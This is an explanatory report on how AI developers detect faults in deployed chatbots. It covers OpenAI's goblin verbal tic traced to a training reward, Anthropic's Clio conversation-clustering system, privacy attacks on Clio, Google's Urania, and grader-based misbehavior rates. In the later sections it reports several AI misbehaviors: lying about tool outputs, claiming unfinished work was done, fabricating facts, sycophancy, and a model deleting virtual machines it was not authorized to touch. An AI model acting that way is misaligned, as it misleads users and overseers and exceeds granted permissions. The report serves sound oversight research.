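OpenAI doesn't say when it found the cause. The best available marker is its retirement of Nerdy in mid-March, about four months after the first count. Detection time is harder to state because OpenAI measured the habit within weeks of GPT-5.1's release but treated it as a fault only after GPT-5.4. OpenAI also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The flattering update took three days to recognize, but it prompted a public outcry, whereas occasional mentions of goblins were easy to ignore.

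OpenAI found the cause too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

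Much of the public learned of the problem from that instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people noticed the line in Codex's system prompt about a week after GPT-5.5 came out. Mother Jones credits Wired with the first report, on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

### What outsiders could find

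Some outsiders confirmed the habit before OpenAI explained it. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, posted a chart of how often GPT models used "goblin," "gremlin" and "troll" in its traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arena as saying that it gave the models no instruction against mentioning creatures. Gizmodo described one user's chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" several times in a day.

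Finding the cause was much harder from outside OpenAI. The LessWrong writer spent about an hour trying to provoke the habit with short, single questions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked ten times each what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n," GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The writer took the results as evidence against the habit being a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and leaned toward thinking that coding personas sometimes brought it out.

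Ten answers are too few to find a rare habit. If one answer in 100 contained a goblin, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. At one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. The questions also asked ChatGPT to name a creature, while the fault was bringing one up unasked, as in a conversation about ovens. A reader who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humor replied that goblins appeared in every other turn of one conversation. The writer was partly right to suspect a persona, but only OpenAI could compare the scores from its reward signals.

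### How well the evidence supports the attribution

Attribution requires three findings, and OpenAI reports two of them. Its same-task comparison provides the first, though OpenAI does not report the size of the advantage. Its tracking of the words during training provides the second, though other rewards were active at the same time. The third is missing because OpenAI does not report repeating the training with only the Nerdy reward removed.

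The evidence is still much stronger than for the flattering update, for which OpenAI published none of the three. It makes the Nerdy reward the likely main cause of the goblins in Nerdy responses. The evidence that the reward also caused the goblins in other responses is weaker, because it consists of two rates rising together and a search of the data for a later model.

Goblin mentions fell in one of the production models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, after mid-March, but OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the Nerdy personality. Removing a personality setting changes the mix of responses without changing the model. If Nerdy users had moved to other settings and seen goblins mentioned at the usual rate there, the overall rate would have fallen by about 66% from this change alone. The drop therefore can't show whether removing the reward from training worked.

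The evidence from GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question either. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Reused training data could explain the increase. The Nerdy reward could too, if it was still used to train GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was.

### What later models show

OpenAI says it removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. The best remaining test of this repair is a model whose training began after it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) dates the replacement of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT to August 6, about nine months after the first count. If the new models were free of the habit, August 6 would be a reasonable date for when the repair reached ordinary chat. However, no count of creature words in any model after GPT-5.5 appears to be public.

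Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer. OpenAI's September notes on two of its GPT-6 models describe efforts to reduce stock terms and awkward phrasing, but they include only selected examples and no overall rate of tics.

Outsiders could make the count, as Arena did for the earlier models, if they collected enough answers and gave the model no instruction against mentioning creatures. They would also need to record exact versions and dates. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi, a Chinese developer, launched a model on September 22 and replaced it three days later with a less repetitive version under the same name. A low count in OpenAI's newer models would not show which change caused the fall, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data as part of the same repair.

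## Clustering conversations without reading them: Clio and similar systems

OpenAI could count uses of "goblin" because an employee had already noticed the word. Clio, a system that Anthropic announced in December 2024, looks for patterns that nobody has identified yet. It sorts a large sample of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into groups and gives analysts a description of each group, so they can see what is common without reading anyone's messages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its design and tests in *Clio*. The system's usual summaries describe what users ask for, which limits the faults it can reveal.

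### From conversation to map

A run starts with a random sample of conversations and then takes five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it. Anthropic calls each attribute it extracts a facet. The most common question is what the user wants from the assistant, and the answer can be at most two sentences long. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
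2. An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then places k centers among them, assigns each summary to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
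4. Claude sorts the clusters under broader headings, and repeats this until thousands of clusters sit under a few dozen categories.
5. An analyst explores the clusters on a map that places similar topics near each other. The analyst can color the map by another facet, such as language, growth or how often Claude refused.

In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online, and told the chatbot not to give generic answers. Clio put the conversation in a cluster called "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings." Two levels up in the hierarchy, that cluster came under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment." Neither the cluster names nor Clio's summary of the conversation contains anything about the chatbot's reply.

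The sampling method also affects the results. Clio can sample conversations directly, or it can sample Claude's answers and keep only the latest one from each conversation. Under the second method, a conversation with 20 answers is up to 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. If a fault builds up over long conversations, the two methods could give different rates for it in the same week.

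### What each privacy layer removes

Tamkin and colleagues judged that a formal privacy guarantee would be hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so they relied on four layers of protection, expecting each to catch some of what the others miss.

| Layer | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Conversation summary | Names, places, contact details and other proper nouns, which the model has instructions to omit |
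| Minimum cluster size | Clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts |
| Cluster description | Private details that survived in the summaries, which the model has instructions to leave out |
| Cluster audit | Whole clusters whose descriptions still seem to a model to contain private information |

To test the layers, the researchers had a model score text from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (no identifying detail). They accepted scores of 3 or higher. A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of conversation summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The researchers report a sample of 5,000 conversations in their main text but 25,000 in a table of runs.

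The scoring model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. Even so, a score of zero leaks means only that the model detected none. It would also miss any kind of leak it had not learned to detect.

Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio without the minimum cluster size or the cluster audit, and staff can link its results to individual accounts. The published limits on what Clio can show therefore apply mainly to the research version. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorized employees can see the safety team's results.

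### How well it recovers known topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. They generated these from 20 known categories, such as financial planning and book discussions. Clio grouped the conversations without access to the categories, and Claude then assigned each group to the category that fit best. This process put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

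On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects such as illegal drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the synthetic conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

People also checked individual steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. The most common summary error was omitting some of the user's requests from long conversations on several topics.

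All of these tests measure how well Clio identifies what a conversation is about. None of them checks whether a cluster would reveal a fault planted in Claude's answers. The 94% figure therefore doesn't estimate recall for reward-induced faults, and the paper gives no such estimate.

Clustering conversations this way is affordable. The researchers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for using the small model to read and summarize them. At that rate, a million conversations would cost roughly $490.

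### What Anthropic's safety team found

The team first used Clio to find coordinated abuse. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, dates this discovery to late September 2024. Other clusters exposed accounts generating explicit role-play from an identical prompt and accounts reselling access to Claude.

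The team also ran Clio when it expected surprises, to find harms that nobody had thought to test for. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and the team clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. It ran similar searches on political conversations before the 2024 US election. The team reports that it refined its safeguards and removed some accounts.

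For the third use, the researchers looked for errors in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the automated filters that flag prompts or answers that break its usage policy. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements pointed to mistakes by the classifiers. They flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of explicit material. In one cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations.

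None of these cases traced a fault to a reward. The abuse and election searches covered users' activity, and the classifier study covered Anthropic's filters. The desktop search came closest because it covered a new model's behavior just after release. But Anthropic again describes changing safeguards and acting against accounts, not finding a habit that Claude had learned in training.

Clio has had some influence on training, however. Willison quotes a speaker, apparently from Anthropic, who says the company uses it to make Claude refuse fewer reasonable requests. Staff look at the topics, then have people and models produce new training data in those areas without using the conversations themselves. This could correct a fault that a reward had caused. But the speaker doesn't say what caused the refusals, and new examples can fix a behavior without anyone knowing its cause.

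### Questions about Claude's own conduct

An analyst can also use Clio to ask about Claude's behavior, such as whether it pushed back, refused or corrected itself, and then see in which topics it did so most often. By 2026, Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and that year it let three outside groups write their own questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) summarizes the early results.

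The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford examined how Claude's behavior relates to users' feelings. Users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Eccentric behavior was associated with more intellectual engagement. The summary gives no rates. The influence could run in either direction, since a friendly user may prompt warmer answers.

If users' ratings follow the same pattern, a reward based on them could favor warmth over disagreement, as OpenAI suspects happened with the flattering update. A measure of engagement might also favor an odd verbal habit. The early results don't cover ratings or rewards, so they can't show that either happened.

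Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. A monitor that treated every sign of friction as a fault would therefore flag many exchanges that ended well.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, studied the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare the two periods. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked estimates of this kind against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The same design could show, for example, whether Claude disagreed with users less often after an update. But people may bring different tasks to a new model, so a change in the rate wouldn't be enough to show that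 the model caused it, let alone a reward used in training.

Anthropic does not mention changing Claude's training as a result of these studies. It has also used Clio to collect data on the emotions that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, expressed during limited outside use, according to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card, in *Clio*.

Clio answers each question for every conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a criticism of Claude's behavior, Claude will supply one even when it behaved well. If 20 of 1,000 conversations contained a real mistake, a question about Claude's worst mistake could still produce close to 1,000 answers, and their clusters would make serious mistakes look common. Anthropic recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier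 to select the conversations worth examining.

The instructions for naming clusters have a similar effect because they tell Claude that names which "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred." This helps a safety team find abuse but exaggerates problems in a study of ordinary use.

These errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the clusters with the conversations behind them. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected faulty wording had produced misleading categories.

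Anthropic also altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study before handing over the results, mainly to hide methods that some users used to get around safeguards. These edits probably removed little evidence of faults caused by reward models. The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic has released the aggregate data.

### Outside tests of Clio's privacy

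For the same 2026 release, Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published clusters. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach but plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger kind of attack and got a less reassuring result. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations, an invented patient's medical conversation, and conversations designed to make the cluster descriptions reveal the patient's disease. The attacker knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. When Claude models ran the pipeline, the attack identified the disease for 39 of 100 patients, compared with 22 when guessing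 from those three facts alone.

Larger samples protected patients better. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident, the attack exposed 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 conversations and 2% in a sample of 100,000. The few guesses the attacker still made were all correct.

The researchers could confidently extract a disease from 163 descriptions across four families of models, and the cluster auditor rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone by themselves. Anthropic's own measurements would have missed this kind of failure because they relied on a similar auditor.

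Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical on the real system, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that malicious actors already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude. They tested the attack on a copy of the system, using invented patients, so they showed a weakness in the method without exposing anyone's data.

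### Formal guarantees and what they cost

Google's Urania replaces Clio's instructions to omit private details with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published output. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any possible set of outputs,

P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it) + δ

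and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 5, including a conversation can make an output up to about 148 times as likely, leaving δ aside.

Urania meets this limit by adding random noise at each point where information could leak. It computes cluster centers with a noisy form of k-means and assigns each conversation to its nearest center. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. For each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

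Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations, then measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The total ε below is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Approximate clusters | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | Not reported | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 3,700 | 72% |
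| Low privacy | 14 | 3,300 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | Not reported | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 300 | 8% |

The loss is worst for anyone looking for something unusual. Between the first two noisy settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which kinds.

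A model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons. But both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judge rated them separately, so the preference doesn't show that Urania's summaries are good. Comparing two summaries of one conversation also can't reveal that a whole topic is missing.

Urania held up better than Clio against the same attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania with Claude models and a deliberately loose ε of 25, 48% of the attack's confident guesses were right, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the figure was 65%. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, also helped design Urania. Urania's guarantee protects only single conversations, and a regular user may have hundreds in the sample.

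The design is already in use at Google. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to generate or edit images.

Private methods often publish each attribute separately, which is another problem for monitoring. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five such methods, describes this as the usual approach to discovering new categories. OpenAI's main clue in the goblin case was that two attributes, the personality setting and the word, occurred together. Separate totals for each attribute would not have shown this.

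Other developers have designed systems that reveal less because they extract less information from conversations. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use removes personal details and then applies five classifiers with fixed lists of labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed lists make it harder to leak an unexpected detail, but they also mean the system can't discover kinds of behavior that aren't on them.

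### Why a fault can vanish from the clusters

The most serious loss of information happens in the first step, when Clio summarizes each conversation. If someone asks how to clean an oven and Claude calls ovens filthy little goblins, Clio's usual summary will record only a request for cleaning advice. Flattering and honest reviews of the same bad business plan would get the same summary and land in the same cluster. An analyst could ask about Claude's style instead, but they would have to suspect the fault already to ask a precise question, and a vague question may lead Claude to find something odd in every conversation.

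A fault that appears in the summaries can still be missing from the name Claude gives the cluster. If 2% of the summaries in a cluster mention undeserved praise, the sample of 50 that Claude reads would contain one such summary on average, and Claude is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not one or two.

In a run on 250,000 conversations, a fault that affects 20 in every 100,000 would appear in 50. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the value in Annamalai and colleagues' tests, those conversations could form their own cluster only if every one of them landed in it. But if Clio groups by topic and the average cluster has 100 conversations, there will be 2,500 clusters, and the 50 faulty conversations may be scattered among dozens of them. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum for privacy, which would hide the fault even if all 50 were grouped together. The safety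 version drops the minimum, but that wouldn't help if the conversations were scattered.

Clustering therefore suits faults tied to a subject. If Claude began refusing questions about household chemicals, an analyst who colored the map by refusals might see one area change within a single run. A slight increase in praise across every topic would not visibly change the map.

The published studies also leave out a large part of Claude's use. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed only the free and Pro versions of the Claude website, and the 2026 studies also excluded Team and Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude from their own software through the API. METR's Claude Code sample included only individual subscribers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Faults that arise mostly in long programming tasks for companies could therefore be rare in these samples but common in practice.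 The safety version does include some API traffic, but Anthropic keeps those results internal and exempts certain customers whose agreements prohibit storing their data.

### How often Clio runs

Anthropic hasn't published a schedule for running Clio in the original paper or the accounts of the 2026 studies. Tamkin and colleagues list four runs, each covering one to three weeks of conversations between October 17 and November 14, 2024, with samples of 25,000 to about 2.3 million conversations. They also describe extra runs around launches and elections, but don't say how many there were or how soon each one finished.

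The outside studies were much slower. Anthropic began working with the three groups in February 2026, drew the conversations from April and May, and published the first findings in August. During that time, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final design of each study, its staff checked every cluster by hand, and the groups had about 60 days to analyze the results. If the conversations had shown a problem like the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within five days, the findings would have appeared months after the fix.

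Internal runs could be far quicker, because the computing is cheap and Anthropic's staff don't need to prepare data for outsiders. But Anthropic doesn't report how long detection took for any fault in Claude's behavior that Clio found first. Clio's coverage is also unknown, since the paper gives the size of each sample but not the total traffic it came from, and no test has measured how often a habit in Claude's answers shows up in the clusters.

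## Counting known faults with classifiers and graders

Once a developer can define a fault, it can count cases directly instead of relying on them to form a cluster. It gives a grader model a written definition, runs it over a sample of real answers and counts the matches. OpenAI has published such counts for 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. These counts are easy to misread because most of the faults are very rare, so a small error rate in the grader, or an ordinary change in what users ask about, can change a count as much as a new model does.

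### Why misuse classifiers miss most reward-induced faults

Misuse classifiers check live traffic for violations of a usage policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of such filters. Some monitor the model's internal activity while it writes about sensitive subjects and can stop an answer partway through. Others scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, and others look for patterns across many conversations. OpenAI estimates that the cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier filters did. The new filters also block some harmless requests, which users can retry on a weaker model.

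Reward-induced faults usually break no usage policy, so these filters would let through undeserved praise for a business plan, just as OpenAI's safety evaluations would. They can also miss much more harmful behavior. In one case, an OpenAI employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the work running on them and removed files. A misuse filter has little to flag here, because both the cleanup the user wanted and the commands were ordinary. OpenAI found the case with a separate monitor that checks the model's conduct. It suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible for such behavior, but hasn't traced it to a reward.

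Misuse classifiers help when a fault happens to produce forbidden content. A rise in content flags led OpenAI to withdraw its new version of o4-mini. This may have been such a case, though the company never said what caused the rise.

A grader starts from a definition of the fault. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, as the grader, with separate instructions for each of the 20 categories. It labeled only the last answer in each sampled conversation. For faults such as deception, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Running a reasoning model 20 times over every ChatGPT answer would be very expensive, so such graders usually check a sample, after users have received the answers.

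OpenAI has since moved part of this work to live traffic. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announces misalignment monitoring for all outside use of the model that involves tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code. The company accepted that this would take significant computing power. The monitoring would not cover a flattering answer that the model writes without a tool.

### Rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

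These are some of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real ChatGPT traffic, per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true after reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 |
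| Lying about tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents one | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Mental health | Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |

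Thirteen of the 20 categories became more common and the other seven became less common. Lies about tools more than tripled, and answers that encouraged emotional reliance became 2.5 times as common. The most common fault, fabricated facts, still affected only about one answer in 310.

The 20 categories don't include sycophancy or verbal tics, the two faults that OpenAI has explained most fully, so the rates don't directly measure either one. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy, but a model can praise a bad business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the model.

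A faulty reward could plausibly explain several of the categories. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI lists cheating and overconfidence among the habits that reinforcement learning can teach, and lying about tools could be another. But other explanations fit the same rates, so the rates can't establish the cause.

GPT-5.4 may simply have used tools more often. Suppose both models misstated the result in 1% of the answers for which they used a tool. If GPT-5.2 used tools in 6.5% of its answers and GPT-5.4 in 20.7%, the rates would be 65 and 207 per 100,000, almost exactly the published figures, even though both models were equally honest. Dividing the number of lies by the number of answers that used a tool would show whether GPT-5.4 lied more often when it used tools or just used them more. Similarly, the rise in emotional reliance could come from a reward, a new system prompt or more users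 coming to ChatGPT for company.

### When OpenAI counted, and whose conversations

Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, days 7 to 21 after the model's release. Their GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from December 11 to January 31. The comparison is therefore between two weeks in March and seven weeks that include the winter holidays, when people may use a chatbot differently.

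They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode that users can choose for individual conversations
- traffic from OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models
- Codex, the coding agent
- conversations with attached files

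The study covered only the Thinking models, which write a chain of thought. But when GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said its fast model answers most questions, and the flattering update also changed a model that didn't reason before answering. The true rate of emotional reliance across ChatGPT could therefore be higher or lower than 32.1. The rate for lying about tools is also incomplete, because it leaves out programmers who use Codex and the API, and they depend heavily on tools.

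Even careful counts can contain simple mistakes. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and the earlier rates they would use for comparison. They entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and corrected it during the analysis. With the wrong figure, the rate would have appeared to more than quadruple, when it actually rose by 20%.

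### Sensitive conversations in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) breaks down the 65–80% improvement from the October 3 update by subject. It also estimates how often users showed signs of distress.

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fewer bad answers: live traffic | Fewer bad answers: automated test | Fewer bad answers: clinicians' ratings |
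|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The shares of users and messages describe what people wrote, not faults in ChatGPT's answers. About 1,500 in every million weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, as did 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's later rate of answers that encouraged emotional reliance was similar, at 32.1 per 100,000. But the two rates come from different models, dates and definitions, so their similarity doesn't show that nearly every attached user got a harmful answer.

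The three measures of improvement disagree, partly because they have different baselines. The live figures are relative to the August 15 version of GPT-5, the automated test results to the previous GPT-5 model, and the clinicians' ratings to GPT-4o. The automated test and the clinicians' ratings also used conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. On this kind of test, the old model responded acceptably in only about half the conversations involving emotional reliance. OpenAI warns in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card that such error rates don't represent average traffic.

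The live figures are closer to what users experienced, but OpenAI doesn't report the rate of bad answers before or after the update. It attributes the estimated 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and added safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

Bad answers are also hard to define exactly. When several clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed 71–77% of the time. A grader can't agree with all of them, and one clinician's labels are an imperfect standard for checking it. Similarly, the grader OpenAI used to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify real errors that the reviewers had missed.

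Definitions also change over time. OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with those from October. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped. If a developer made the same change to its live counts, the merged category would start with a higher rate than either old one, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

### How many answers a developer has to read

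Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 answers show a fault, a rate of 0.0002. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is sound is 0.9998. The chance that every answer in a sample of n is sound is 0.9998 multiplied by itself n times. For any rate p, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

P(at least one sighting) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18% in a sample of 1,000 answers, 86% in 10,000 and 95% in 15,000. A 95% chance requires about 3 ÷ p answers, where p is the fault's true rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the same relationship in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* for a sample of 100,000, where a fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if its true rate is about 3 per 100,000.

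A single sighting isn't much evidence, because the grader may have made a mistake or one user may have made a very strange request. Williams and colleagues required at least ten sightings in about 700,000 answers, which led to the threshold of about 3 per 100,000 given earlier.

That threshold is higher than ten in 700,000, because the number of cases in a random sample varies. If the expected number is λ, the chance of getting exactly k cases is approximately:

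P(k cases) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The chance of getting fewer than ten cases is the sum of the probabilities of getting each number from zero to nine. That chance is 46% when the expected number is 10, 7% when it is 15, and 0.5% when it is 20.

The researchers accepted a 5% chance of missing anything. They allowed for as many as ten different new faults, so they divided the 5% by ten and required no more than a 0.5% chance of missing each one. That calls for an expected 20 cases:

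20 ÷ 700,000 = 0.0000286, or about 2.9 per 100,000

The threshold is inversely proportional to the sample size. It would be 0.29 per 100,000 with 7 million answers, and 10 per 100,000 with 200,000 answers, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample. A search of the smaller sample could easily have missed a new fault as rare as the mental-health category, at 3.5 per 100,000.

The calculation assumes perfect recall. If the search recognized only half the cases and still had to find ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it recognized one case in ten, the threshold would be 29 per 100,000, almost as high as GPT-5.4's rate for emotional reliance. The researchers support the assumption with one relatively common fault that their search would have found, and they call this limited evidence.

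### When most flags are wrong

A rare fault leaves the grader with an enormous number of sound answers to misjudge. Take a fault with a true rate of 35 per 100,000, and a grader that recognizes 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound ones. In 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 31.5 and wrongly flag about 100. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be:

31.5 ÷ (31.5 + 100) = 24%

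A developer that reported every flag as a fault would give a rate of about 131 per 100,000, nearly four times the true one. The same grader would do very well on a common fault:

| True rate per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 35 | 31.5 | 100 | 24% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |

OpenAI compares finding unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

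False flags also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate in the example doubled from 35 to 70, the number of flags would rise by only 24%, from about 131 to 163.

OpenAI's graders must wrongly flag a much smaller share of sound answers than the one in this example. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, so even if all those flags were wrong, it misjudged less than 0.004% of sound answers. Some of the flags could still be mistakes, but how many can't be determined from the published rates. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may have limited precision for rare behavior and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

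If a developer knows a grader's precision and recall, it can correct the count:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a monitor that checked chains of thought for deception. The monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3, an older reasoning model, and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. Applying the formula to the GPT-5 figure gives a corrected rate of 2.0%.

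That correction is valid only if the monitor is as precise in real use as it was on the test set, and precision depends on how common the fault is. If half the test conversations were deceptive, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest ones to reach 84% recall and 81% precision. It can't have flagged honest answers that often in real use, because it flagged only 2.1% of all answers. So either much less than half of the test set was deceptive, or its honest conversations were unusually hard to judge. If precision in real use were 40%, GPT-5's corrected rate would be 1.0%.

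Graders also make systematic errors, which larger samples don't remove. When GPT-5.5 got a low score on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate offensive text. Its policies allow such translations. If a grader that made this error ran on live traffic and more people began using ChatGPT as a translator, the measured rate of hateful content would rise.

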